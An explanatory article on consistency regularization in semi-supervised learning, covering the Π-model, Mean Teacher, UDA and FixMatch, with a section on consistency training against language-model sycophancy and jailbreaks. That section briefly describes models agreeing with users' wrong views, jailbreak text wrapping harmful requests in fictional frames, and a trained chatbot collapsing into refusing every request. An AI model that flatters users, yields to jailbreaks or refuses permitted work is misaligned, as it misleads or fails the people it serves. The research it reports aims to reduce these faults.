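# Lessons from semi-supervised consistency regularization for robust language model behaviour

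## What consistency regularization is

Consistency regularization trains a neural network to give the same output for an input and for an altered copy of it. If a classifier labels a photograph as a horse but labels it as a deer when it is shifted a few pixels to the left, at least one label is wrong, because the shift doesn't change which animal the photograph shows. Similarly, a language model asked for 2+2 and offered the choices 5 and 4 may pick 4, but pick 5 if the user adds that they like 5, even though the remark doesn't change the sum. In both cases, the disagreement between the two outputs reveals an error even to someone who doesn't know the right answer, and training can reduce the disagreement without anyone supplying that answer.

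Researchers developed consistency regularization for semi-supervised learning, or training on a few labeled examples together with many unlabeled ones. Unlabeled images and texts are nearly free, but labeling them takes human work. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) reports that labeled examples typically make up 1 to 10% of the data. Experimenters usually create this shortage by taking a fully labeled collection, such as CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes), and discarding all but a few thousand or a few hundred labels. They then measure the error rate on separate test images.

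An augmentation is a change made to an input, such as a crop, a shift or a paraphrase. It is label-preserving if it leaves the right answer unchanged, which depends on the task. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) flipped half their training images left to right at random in every dataset except SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. Flipping an image this way preserves the label "horse" but not the label "2".

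When an example has no label, the network's own prediction serves as the training target, called a pseudo-label. Some authors, including Sohn and colleagues, use the term only for predictions rounded to the single most probable class. The copy of the network that supplies the target is the teacher, and the copy that learns to match it is the student. They may be the same network run twice.

Training uses the gradient of a loss, a number that measures error, to adjust the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. When a prediction and its target disagree, training can lower the loss by moving the prediction toward the target or the target toward the prediction. A stop-gradient prevents the second adjustment by treating the target as a constant when the gradient is computed.

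### The loss

With these pieces, the general loss has two terms:

L = average over labeled pairs (x, y) of [−log p(y | x)] + λ × average over unlabeled inputs u of D(q(u), p(u′))

Here p is the student's prediction, a list of probabilities over the classes; u′ is the altered copy of u; q(u) is the teacher's prediction, used as the target; D measures the distance between two predictions; and λ sets how much agreement counts relative to getting the labeled examples right. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially this loss with a stop-gradient on the target, and sets λ to 1 in most of its experiments.

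The labeled term is a cross-entropy, which for a target distribution q and a prediction p is −Σ q(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c. A true label puts all its probability on one class, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the student assigns to that class. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1.

For D, a common choice is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, zero when they are equal:

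KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(c) log [q(c) / p(c)]

Suppose the teacher's output is 90% horse and 10% deer, and the student's is 60% and 40%. Then KL(q ‖ p) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. Swapping the roles gives 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555, or about 0.31. The two results differ because the first distribution supplies the weights. In the swapped version, the student's 40% for deer is four times the teacher's 10%, and the log of that ratio gets a weight of 0.4. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, and a description of a method that uses it must specify which prediction comes first.

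Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out the target's probabilities are. In the example, 0.551 = 0.226 + 0.325. If a stop-gradient holds the target fixed, its entropy is constant, so training on either quantity changes the weights in the same way. Without the stop-gradient, cross-entropy also pushes the target towards more confident predictions, which may or may not be desirable. Several early methods instead used the squared difference, here 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, which stays the same if the target and the prediction are swapped.

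### Why agreement should help

A network that labels every version of a horse photograph "deer" is wrong but has a consistency loss of zero, because the loss measures only whether the outputs agree. The method therefore relies on the assumption that inputs connected by small changes share a label. Ouali and colleagues describe a version of this called the cluster assumption, in which data points form clumps, each clump belongs mostly to one class, and the boundary between classes should run through the empty space between clumps. If a small shift in the input flips the network's output, the boundary runs through a clump, and the consistency term pushes it out.

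Xie and colleagues explain how labels then spread using a graph in which every possible input is a node, and two nodes are joined if the augmentation can turn one into the other. If the augmentation preserves labels, all the inputs in a connected group share a label, so one labeled example determines the label of the rest, including images many steps away that look nothing like it. The risk is that one false link, such as a crop that cuts out the horse and leaves the barn, joins two groups that should be separate.

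The labeled term ties each group to the correct class. Without it, or with too little of it, training can collapse, meaning the network reaches agreement by giving every input the same output or an uninformative one.

### Early methods and their targets

*Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014) developed the idea. Dropout, a standard training technique, switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step, so in effect it trains many slightly different "child" networks that share the weights of one parent. Bachman and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the children's outputs. They compared two children drawn at random, so the target was the output of another noisy copy of the same network. With 100 labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate was 10.8%. The same network trained with the same noise but without the penalty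 had an error rate of 22.9%.

Two years later, Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016) also altered the image itself in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, using random crops and rotations of up to 20 degrees. They passed each image through the network four or five times and penalized the squared difference between every pair of outputs. Because trivial predictions can also agree with each other, they added another term that pushes each prediction towards exactly one class.

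*Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) introduced the Π-model (pronounced "pi-model"), which later work took as its baseline. It runs each image through the network twice, each time with fresh dropout and a fresh augmentation, and penalizes the squared difference between the two outputs. Each output is the target for the other, with no stop-gradient, so training adjusts both. Laine and Aila raised the penalty's weight, λ, from zero over the first 80 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) so that the labels dominated at the start. When they raised it too fast, the network easily got stuck in a solution that did not classify anything meaningfully.

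A single pass makes a noisy target. Temporal ensembling, from the same paper, replaces it with a running average of the network's past predictions for that image. After each epoch the stored average Z becomes αZ + (1 − α)z, where z is the newest prediction and α, a number below 1, sets how much weight past predictions keep. Z starts at zero, so dividing it by 1 − αᵗ after t epochs corrects for the low start. The gradient treats the stored target as a constant, and because the network runs only once per image, training takes about half the time. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, training on the labeled images alone gave an error rate of 34.9%. The Π-model reached 12.4% and temporal ensembling 12.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from training the network to make consistent predictions rather than from averaging the target. With 500 labels on the house numbers, the averaged target helped more,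 cutting the error rate from 6.7% to 5.1%.

Temporal ensembling has an awkward feature, which is that each target changes only once per epoch. In a large dataset the student learns from stale predictions for a long time. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the weights instead of the predictions. After every training step,

teacher weights = α × (old teacher weights) + (1 − α) × (current student weights)

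with α at 0.99 early on and 0.999 later. The teacher is thus a smoothed version of the student's recent past. Its prediction on the unlabeled image is the target, again held constant. With 250 labels on the house numbers, the error rate was 27.8% for labels alone, 9.7% for the Π-model and 4.4% for Mean Teacher.

The results on CIFAR-10 are less clear. With 4,000 labels and the same network design as before, Mean Teacher's error rate of 12.3% was no improvement on temporal ensembling. Tarvainen and Valpola also report 6.3%, but with a much better network. Such differences make error rates from different papers hard to compare. Sohn and colleagues later reran several of the early methods in one codebase, with one architecture. With 250 labels, the Π-model had an error rate of 54% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on the house numbers, while Mean Teacher had 32% and 3.6%. An averaged teacher does seem to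 help, then, especially when labels are scarcest. But the 54% error rate also shows how little simple flips and shifts could do with so few labels.

Tarvainen and Valpola saw that they could improve on a plain Π-model by choosing a better teacher or by choosing the alterations more carefully, and they worked on the teacher.

### From images to prompts

A language model outputs text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it produces a probability distribution over all possible tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of a prompt and a desired response, using the cross-entropy loss at each token of the response. Predicting each token is again a classification problem, with tens of thousands of classes.

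Two faults in the resulting assistants look like failures of consistency. One is sycophancy, agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested and traced it partly to the human ratings used in training, because raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 saved versions of open models from pretraining to release. It found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the versions that had only been pretrained, but present in every version that had been trained further.

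The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counted five ways of measuring it in the literature. A model that stops adopting the answer a user suggests may still back down when the user objects, so a result on one measure may not hold for the others.

The other fault is susceptibility to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is text, such as a fictional frame, that someone adds to a harmful request to get a model to comply when it would refuse the plain request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat the two faults as one problem. They call the plain request the clean prompt, and the same request with a misleading cue or jailbreak text added the wrapped prompt. The clean prompt corresponds to the original photograph, the wrapped prompt to the shifted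 copy, and the model's response to the clean prompt to the pseudo-label. Irpan and colleagues trace their approach to earlier work on image and text classifiers, including that of Xie and colleagues.

Consistency regularization applied to language model behaviour is called consistency training. Its best-known form is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024). BCT fine-tunes a model to answer the wrapped prompt as it answered the clean one. The starting model generates the targets before training begins, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient.

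The parallel is good but imperfect, because the Π-model treats its two passes alike, whereas here the model's behaviour on the clean prompt is always the target. BCT also has no loss term for correct answers, so it trains the model to match whatever it does on the clean prompt, right or wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume good behaviour on clean prompts, and they filtered their training data to ensure this.

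What counts as "the same output" is also less obvious. The difference between two predictions over ten classes can be measured directly, but two essays can agree in substance and share hardly a sentence, so researchers have to choose what must match. BCT matches the words of the response, and Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the network's internal activations. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) match only how often a chosen behaviour occurs and leave the rest of the response unconstrained.

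Three questions matter for every consistency regularization method, whether its inputs are photographs or prompts: which augmentation to use, what prevents collapse, and how far the result generalizes. Shifting an image by one pixel adds almost nothing to training, while an augmentation that changes the right answer teaches the model an error. With prompts, it can be hard to tell whether the right answer has changed, because a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. A classifier can collapse by giving every input the same label, and a chatbot can collapse by refusing every request, since both behaviours are perfectly consistent. Generalization is probably a harder test for language models than for image classifiers. The usual benchmarks draw a classifier's test images from the same collection as its training images, but people keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a language model has to behave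 consistently under wrappers its developers never thought to include.

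## Unsupervised Data Augmentation and the choice of augmentation

Tarvainen and Valpola improved the teacher, while Xie and colleagues kept it simple and worked on the augmentations. Their method, Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), replaces the small shifts and flips of earlier methods with stronger augmentations that other researchers had developed for fully labeled training. They hypothesized that the augmentations that help most when every example has a label would also help most when few do.

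### One training step

Each training step uses a small batch of labeled examples and a larger batch of unlabeled ones, 64 and 448 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The loss on the labeled batch is the usual cross-entropy. For each unlabeled input, the network makes one prediction on the original and another on a strongly augmented copy. The first prediction is the target, computed with the current parameters and no gradient, so the teacher is the current student rather than an average of past students as in Mean Teacher. The total loss adds the cross-entropy between the two predictions to the labeled loss.

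For images, "the original" is itself lightly augmented. The unlabeled images get the same simple crops and flips as the labeled ones before the network predicts their targets, so that it predicts from the kind of image it has learned to label.

Some of those targets will be wrong, especially early on. Confidence masking drops an unlabeled example from the consistency loss unless the target gives some class a probability above a threshold, which is 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers and 0.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. (FixMatch later made such a threshold central.) Sharpening then makes the surviving targets more confident. A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities, and sharpening divides the scores by a temperature τ first:

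q(y) = exp(z_y / τ) / Σ exp(z_c / τ), summed over all classes c

With τ = 0.4, the value in the image experiments, a prediction of 90% horse and 10% deer becomes 99.6% and 0.4%.

When there are few labeled examples, the network memorizes them long before it has learned much from the unlabeled data. Training signal annealing counters this by ignoring a labeled example whenever the network already gives the correct class a probability above a threshold, which rises from chance level to 1 over the course of training. Although it is described in an appendix, annealing had a large effect on Yelp-5, where the task is to predict a review's star rating from one to five. A network trained from scratch on 2,500 labels alone had an error rate of 50.80%, and adding UDA without annealing gave 50.81%. When UDA was combined with annealing, using a threshold that rose slowly at first and fast at the end,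 the error rate fell to 41.35%. Both UDA runs used the same augmentation, so a good augmentation was not enough by itself.

### Augmentations for images and text

For images, Unsupervised Data Augmentation uses RandAugment. Its predecessor, AutoAugment, needs labels to search for the best combination of image operations. RandAugment skips the search and picks two operations at random for each image from a list of 15, gives each a random strength, and applies each with probability 0.5. The list includes rotation, changes in contrast and brightness, color inversion, and Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image. When Xie and colleagues shortened the list, the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose, which suggests that variety accounts for much of the benefit.

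For text, Unsupervised Data Augmentation mainly used back-translation, in which one model translates a passage from English into French and another translates it back, producing a paraphrase. A temperature setting controls the randomness in the choice of each translated word. At 0, the paraphrases of a passage are faithful but identical, while at 1 they vary a great deal but are barely readable. Values between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best.

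Back-translation gives little control over which words survive, which is a problem when a few keywords settle the topic. For DBPedia, a set of topics drawn from Wikipedia, Xie and colleagues therefore replaced individual words according to their TF-IDF score, which is high for a word that is frequent in one text but rare in the whole collection. A word with score s is replaced with probability

min(p × (C − s) / Z, 1)

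where C is the highest score in the text, Z is the average of C − s over its words, and p is 0.7. The top-scoring word always stays, because C − s is zero, while a word with an average value of C − s has a 70% chance of going. The replacements are also mostly uninformative words, so that a new keyword doesn't slip in.

These choices reflect three requirements for good noise. It should be valid, meaning that it preserves the correct label. It should be diverse, because the network learns more from large changes than from tiny ones. It should also suit the task, supplying knowledge that the few available labels don't, such as the fact that a rotated horse is still a horse or that a reworded film review keeps its verdict. Validity and diversity are in tension because each additional change could alter the correct label.

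Xie and colleagues isolated the effect of augmentation by changing only that part of the method. The table gives error rates in percent. The "all labels" column shows ordinary supervised training with augmentation, and the "few labels" column shows UDA. The exception is the Yelp-5 row without augmentation, where both columns show supervised training.

| Task | Augmentation | All labels | Few labels |
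|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 or 4,000 labels) | Crop and flip | 5.36 | 10.94 |
| | Cutout | 4.42 | 5.43 |
| | RandAugment | 4.23 | 4.32 |
| Yelp-5 (650,000 or 2,500 labels) | None | 38.36 | 50.80 |
| | Random word swaps | 37.24 | 43.38 |
| | Back-translation | 36.71 | 41.35 |

The choice of image augmentation changes the error rate by up to 1.1 points when all the labels are used and by up to 6.6 points with only 4,000 labels, where RandAugment nearly closes the gap to full supervision. The augmentations rank the same in both settings, as Xie and colleagues predicted, although three options on each of two tasks are too few to establish a rule.

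On Yelp-5, replacing words with random ones improves results by 7.4 points, compared with 9.5 for back-translation, even though it makes no attempt to preserve meaning. A long review can lose several words and still be obviously angry. Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, also found random replacement generally competitive with back-translation.

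Harmful prompts are harder to augment without changing the correct label, because the harmful part may be one phrase in an otherwise innocent text. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained a small classifier to flag such prompts, using FixMatch and two related methods. They found that back-translation often changed too little or, with Russian as the intermediate language, changed the text completely. They therefore had language models paraphrase each text lightly while preserving its intent. They measured performance by F1 score, which is 1 for a classifier that catches every harmful prompt and raises no false alarms. With 200 labels, and tested on prompts from a different collection, the classifier scored 0.642 when trained on the labeled data alone. Adding unlabeled data with FixMatch lowered the score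 to 0.546 when the augmentation was back-translation and raised it to 0.670 when it was paraphrasing.

The rewrites did worse than back-translation when the task was to flag harmful responses instead of prompts. Again with 200 labels and texts from that other collection, back-translation scored 0.640 and the rewrites scored 0.571. Dinută and colleagues attribute this to the small models that wrote the paraphrases, which sometimes produced noise. *Semantic Consistency Regularization with Large Language Models for Semi-supervised Sentiment Analysis* (2025) also replaces back-translation with model-written variations. Unlike a translation model, a language model can follow instructions about what to keep, but someone still has to check that it did.

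### How many labels the graph needs

We can count how many labels an augmentation requires using the graph from the previous section, which joins two inputs if the augmentation can turn one into the other. Call each connected group of inputs a component, and let k be the number of components. Ordinary supervised augmentation carries a label only to the neighbors of a labeled example. The consistency loss also applies between unlabeled examples, so it can carry the label through the whole component. A label can therefore reach any test example whose component contains a labeled example, and covering every component takes at least k labels.

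Let P_i be the probability that a randomly drawn example belongs to component i, and draw m labeled examples independently. Each misses component i with probability 1 − P_i, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − P_i)^m. The test example itself lands in component i with probability P_i. Multiplying the two and adding over the components gives the first part of the theorem that Xie and colleagues prove:

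Pr(label cannot be inferred) = Σ P_i (1 − P_i)^m

If the components are equally likely, this reduces to (1 − 1/k)^m. With 20 labels and 10 components, the chance of failure is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With 100 components it is 0.99^20, or about 82%. A stronger augmentation adds links that merge components, so the chance of failure with the same 20 labels is much lower. If the augmentation preserves labels, there can't be fewer components than classes, so the best case is one component per class.

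The second part of the theorem is that a number of labels proportional to k/ε is enough to reduce the failure rate to the order of ε. The published proof treats equal components as the worst case, which is wrong when labels are plentiful. With 20 labels, two equal components give a failure rate of about one in a million, but a 95%/5% split of the examples gives 1.8%, because the labels often miss the smaller component. The result still holds, because each term P(1 − P)^m in the failure rate is at most 1/(em), where e is about 2.718, so the sum over components is at most k/(em). For 10 components, 74 labels guarantee a failure rate below 5%, however uneven the components are.

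The formula does not include the amount of unlabeled data because it assumes that training has already enforced agreement along every link. In practice, the amount matters a lot. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, UDA had an error rate of 5.4% with 50,000 unlabeled images and 23.2% with 10,000. Even 4,000 labels did not make up for the missing images, since the error rate with 10,000 unlabeled images was still 10.3%.

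The theorem also assumes that the augmentation is in-domain, label-preserving and reversible. In-domain means that it produces only inputs that could occur in the unlabeled data, and reversible means that if it can turn A into B, it can also turn B into A. Xie and colleagues call these assumptions simplistic, and their own augmentations violate them. Color inversion produces negatives, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, and no crop can restore the pixels that another crop removed. The method still works, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of why diversity helps than as a guarantee.

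A prompt wrapper can break all three assumptions. Wrappers built from templates may not resemble anything a real user would send, and agreement on them would then be weak evidence about the wrapped prompts that people do send. A fictional frame doesn't change the right response to a harmful request, but it can change what counts as a good answer to a harmless question. A procedure that adds a misleading cue to a prompt never removes one, so it is not reversible.

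Another difference, probably more important, is that a wrapper links a prompt only to its own wrapped versions, while crops and paraphrases can link one horse photograph or film review to another through a chain of small steps. With wrappers, each question is its own component, so k is the number of questions and a correct answer to one question cannot spread through the graph to another. By this reasoning, training on wrapped prompts can't be expected to supply answers the model lacks. Real networks do generalize from one question to another, but the theorem gives no reason to count on it.

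### What remains to be gained after pretraining

Every modern language model has already learned from an enormous amount of unlabeled text. Xie and colleagues provide an early answer to whether a consistency loss still adds anything. They ran UDA from four starting points: a network with random weights, two sizes of BERT (a 2018 language model that learned by filling in hidden words), and the larger BERT after it had also practiced filling in words on the task's own unlabeled text. Each arrow goes from the percent error rate without UDA to the rate with it. IMDb and Amazon-2 are sets of film and product reviews, respectively, to classify as positive or negative.

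| Starting point | Yelp-5, 2,500 labels | IMDb, 20 labels | Amazon-2, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 50.80 → 41.35 | 43.27 → 25.23 | 45.39 → 16.16 |
| BERT, smaller | 41.00 → 33.80 | 18.40 → 5.45 | 26.75 → 3.96 |
| BERT, larger | 38.90 → 33.54 | 11.72 → 4.78 | 15.54 → 3.93 |
| Larger BERT, further trained | 32.39 → 32.08 | 6.50 → 4.20 | 12.17 → 3.50 |

UDA's best-known result is a 4.20% error rate on IMDb with 20 labels, which beat the 4.32% of the best earlier system, trained on 25,000 labels. This result depended on pretraining as well as consistency training. The further-trained BERT already had an error rate of 6.50% without UDA, and UDA starting from random weights reached only 25.23%.

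On Yelp-5 the gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 0.3. The fill-in training had used the same kind of unlabeled reviews, and it seems to have already provided nearly all the benefit that the consistency loss would have. But UDA still removed about a third of the remaining errors on IMDb and over two thirds on Amazon-2, which are both two-class tasks. So pretraining replaces part of the benefit of consistency training, and how much it replaces depends on the task and perhaps on how scarce the labels are.

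Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, compared the two uses of unlabeled text directly. Starting from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, they tested extra fill-in training on the task's text against FixMatch and four other methods that train on the model's own predictions. Scores are F1 averaged over the classes, in percent. On Yahoo! Answers, a topic task, with 2,000 labels, fill-in training scored 71.5, compared with 69.6 for the best of the five methods and 68.5 for labels alone. On IMDb with 20 labels, the best of the five did better than fill-in training, scoring 94.4 compared with 86.9, and labels alone scored 83.3.

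The methods differed more in their failures. On SST-2, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, FixMatch with 40 labels scored 37.3, half the score from training on the labels alone (74.7), while fill-in training scored 82.6. When the labeled reviews came from one film-review collection and the unlabeled ones from the other, the two methods that Shi and colleagues tested fell to 33, the level of guessing. Fill-in training avoided this drop. It never uses the model's own guesses about the label as targets, so it can't reinforce wrong ones.

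### Evidence from newer models

In image classification, too, pretrained models now rival consistency training. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*, compared published UDA and FixMatch results with those of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. On ImageNet, with 10% of the labels, UDA reached 68.8% accuracy and FixMatch 71.5%. CLIP reached 66.7% with no labels and 74.0% after light tuning on 2% of them, without any unlabeled images. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, with 250 labels, UDA was slightly more accurate than CLIP, at 91.2% to 90.1%. The comparison is useful for choosing between the two approaches, but CLIP is a different network trained on vastly more data, so the results can't show whether adding consistency training to a strong pretrained model helps.

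Measuring what unlabeled data adds requires training the same pretrained model with and without it. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) did this with CLIP and the image-only model DINOv2 in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. They chose six datasets that are hard for these models, including satellite images and retinal scans, and tested two label counts for each. When they trained only a small set of added weights, CLIP averaged 55.7% over the 12 settings with labels alone, 53.7% with FixMatch and 59.7% with SoftMatch. SoftMatch is a variant of FixMatch that weights examples by confidence instead of cutting them off at a threshold. With DINOv2, both methods did worse than labels alone, which averaged 56.0%, compared with 47.6% for FixMatch and 50.2% for SoftMatch.

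Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSSL*, reran these baselines on the same 12 settings and reported each method's results using the configuration with the highest test accuracy. The averages were 55.7% for labels alone, 55.0% for FixMatch and 60.6% for SoftMatch. However, practitioners who are short of labels cannot choose a configuration by test accuracy. When Lin and colleagues chose among the human-designed methods using only label-free measures, they lost between 1.7 and 42.7 points relative to the best choice. Part of the published advantage of semi-supervised methods may therefore be unattainable in practice.

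Unlabeled data still helps most when labels are fewest. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its method's gain over the best comparable method without unlabeled data fell from 10.9 points to 0.3 as the number of labels per class grew.

With strong pretrained models, better targets seem to improve results more dependably than stronger augmentation. Zhang and colleagues got their best averages, 61.0% with CLIP and 61.5% with DINOv2, by fine-tuning several models on the labeled data, having them vote on each unlabeled image, and training on the votes. *Semi-supervised Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method for text. Four differently configured copies of a model answered each unlabeled question, the model combined their answers into one, and training used only the half of the combined answers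 in which the model was most confident. On seven benchmarks, this added between 0 and 1.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.4 and 2.4 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with fine-tuning on the labeled questions alone.

Those gains are small, but larger ones are possible in reasoning tasks, where models learn from rewards for correct answers. *TraPO* (2025) uses a small set of labeled problems to select unlabeled ones, keeping those on which the model's progress during training resembles its progress on the labeled set. With 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled problems, it outperformed training on 45,000 labeled problems on every benchmark tested. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) combines rewards for verified answers with a second language model's scores for the reasoning on unlabeled problems. This raised results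 by 5 to 10 points on several reasoning tasks.

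## FixMatch and the conditions for stable training

Unsupervised Data Augmentation combines strong augmentation with confidence masking, sharpening and training signal annealing. FixMatch keeps the strong augmentation and the masking, rounds each target to a single class, and drops the rest. With so few parts left, Sohn and colleagues could change them one at a time and see which changes made training fail.

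### The algorithm

FixMatch treats each unlabeled image as follows:

1. Alter the image weakly, with a small random shift and usually a random flip, and run the network on it.
2. If the most probable class has a probability of at least 0.95, use that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image for this step.
3. Alter the same image strongly and run the network on the result.
4. Penalize the network, using cross-entropy, for giving the pseudo-label a low probability on the strongly altered copy.

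Together with the labeled images, this gives the loss

L = average over labeled pairs (x, y) of [−log p(y | w(x))] + λ × average over unlabeled images u of [1(max q ≥ τ) × (−log p(ĉ | s(u)))]

Here w and s are the weak and strong alterations, q is the network's prediction on w(u), and ĉ is the most probable class in q. The factor 1(max q ≥ τ) is 1 if the top probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1, with 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images per step.

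Suppose the network gives the weakly altered copy of a photograph a 97% probability of being a horse. This is above the 0.95 threshold, so "horse" becomes the pseudo-label. If the strongly altered copy gets only 40% for "horse", the loss is −log 0.40, or about 0.92, and training raises that probability. The weakly altered copy of a second photograph gets 90% for "deer". This is below the threshold, so the second photograph adds nothing to the loss, whatever the network predicts for its strongly altered copy. The average still counts it, so the unlabeled term for the two photographs is about 0.46.

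Few predictions reach 0.95 early in training, so the unlabeled term starts small and grows without a schedule. Laine and Aila had raised λ gradually, but Sohn and colleagues found they did not need to.

Rounding the target also works as a stop-gradient, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which class is most probable. Otherwise, rounding differs little from sharpening. With two classes, sharpening at the temperature of 0.4 used in Unsupervised Data Augmentation turns 97% into 99.98%. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between rounding and sharpening once the threshold was in place.

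### Accuracy with few labels

FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40 labels (four per class). These runs used CTAugment for strong augmentation. Like RandAugment, it picks operations at random, but it also learns during training how far it can distort an image before the network stops recognizing it. CTAugment comes from *ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), a more elaborate method and FixMatch's closest competitor. The table gives error rates in percent, all from the same codebase.

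| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, with CTAugment | 64.5 | 41.9 | 13.6 |
| Unsupervised Data Augmentation | 29.1 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| ReMixMatch | 19.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| FixMatch | 11.4 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

The results with 40 labels depend heavily on chance. When Sohn and colleagues trained five times on the same 40 labels, changing only the random seed, the error rate ranged from 5.5% to 13.3%. FixMatch did worse than ReMixMatch on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With 400 labels, its error rate was 50.0%, compared with 44.3% for ReMixMatch.

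The first row matters because a weak baseline can exaggerate the benefit of unlabeled data. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) gave every method, including training on labels alone, the same 1,000 tuning trials. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the Π-model then reduced error from 20.3% to 16.4%, a much smaller gain than the 22 points Laine and Aila had reported. FixMatch's gain is large even over a baseline with strong augmentation.

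### Changing one part at a time

Most of the ablations, which remove or change one part of the method, used a single set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. The full method had an error rate of 4.84% on that set. The standard deviation across different sets of 250 labels was 0.33 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. Changing the augmentations had far larger effects.

When Sohn and colleagues used strong augmentation to produce the pseudo-labels as well, the model diverged early in training. MixMatch, ReMixMatch's predecessor, averages the network's predictions on two altered copies of an image to get a target, and Berthelot and colleagues had found that its training did not converge with strong augmentation. They suggest that strong alterations produce such different predictions that the average may be meaningless. For example, one copy might look like a horse and the other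 like a deer. FixMatch does not average, but its target would still change class as the distortions changed. The network also learns from labels only on weakly altered images, so its predictions there are probably its most reliable. ReMixMatch takes its targets from weakly altered images for this reason. Without the weak augmentation, its error rate on one set of 250 labels rose from 5.9% to 29.4%.

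The model overfitted its guessed labels when it guessed them from unaugmented images. Sohn and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that an unaltered image gives the network the same input every time, so it can memorize its guess. Small shifts and flips vary the input without changing the correct label, so an unstable guess will sometimes fall below the confidence threshold.

When weak augmentation replaced strong augmentation on the prediction side, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. In the example above, the network would probably also give a second weakly altered copy of the horse about 97%, for a loss of only 0.03 instead of 0.92. It then learns little except to be more confident in what it already predicts, right or wrong. The Π-model, which also uses weak augmentation on both sides, reached 46% accuracy in the same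 codebase, close to the 45% peak. The high threshold did not prevent the collapse, so stable training depends on making the prediction harder than the target.

The threshold itself had a smaller effect. The table shows the share of unlabeled images that passed the threshold at the end of training, the share of their pseudo-labels that were wrong, and the test error, all in percent.

| Threshold | Images kept | Wrong pseudo-labels | Test error |
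|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 6.40 |
| 0.50 | 100.0 | 5.4 | 5.87 |
| 0.75 | 99.8 | 5.4 | 5.09 |
| 0.90 | 99.2 | 3.9 | 4.90 |
| 0.95 | 98.1 | 3.5 | 4.84 |
| 0.99 | 92.1 | 2.1 | 5.05 |

Only the lowest threshold raised the test error by more than 1.5 points. With ten classes, a threshold of 0.25 excludes almost nothing, so this run approximates FixMatch without a threshold. More wrong pseudo-labels get through, and the network learns them. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. That fits the lower half of the range, but raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 made the pseudo-labels more accurate without reducing the test error.

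The choice of labeled images can also ruin training. In a separate experiment with one label per class, Sohn and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how typical they were of their class. Training on the most typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, while images from the middle of the ranking gave 65%. Training on outliers gave 10%, the same as random guessing. An odd-looking horse may resemble few of the unlabeled horses, so its label does little to help the network recognize them, and the network's confident guesses about the other images start out wrong. The ranking came from models trained on all the labels, so it isn't a practical way to choose which images to label.

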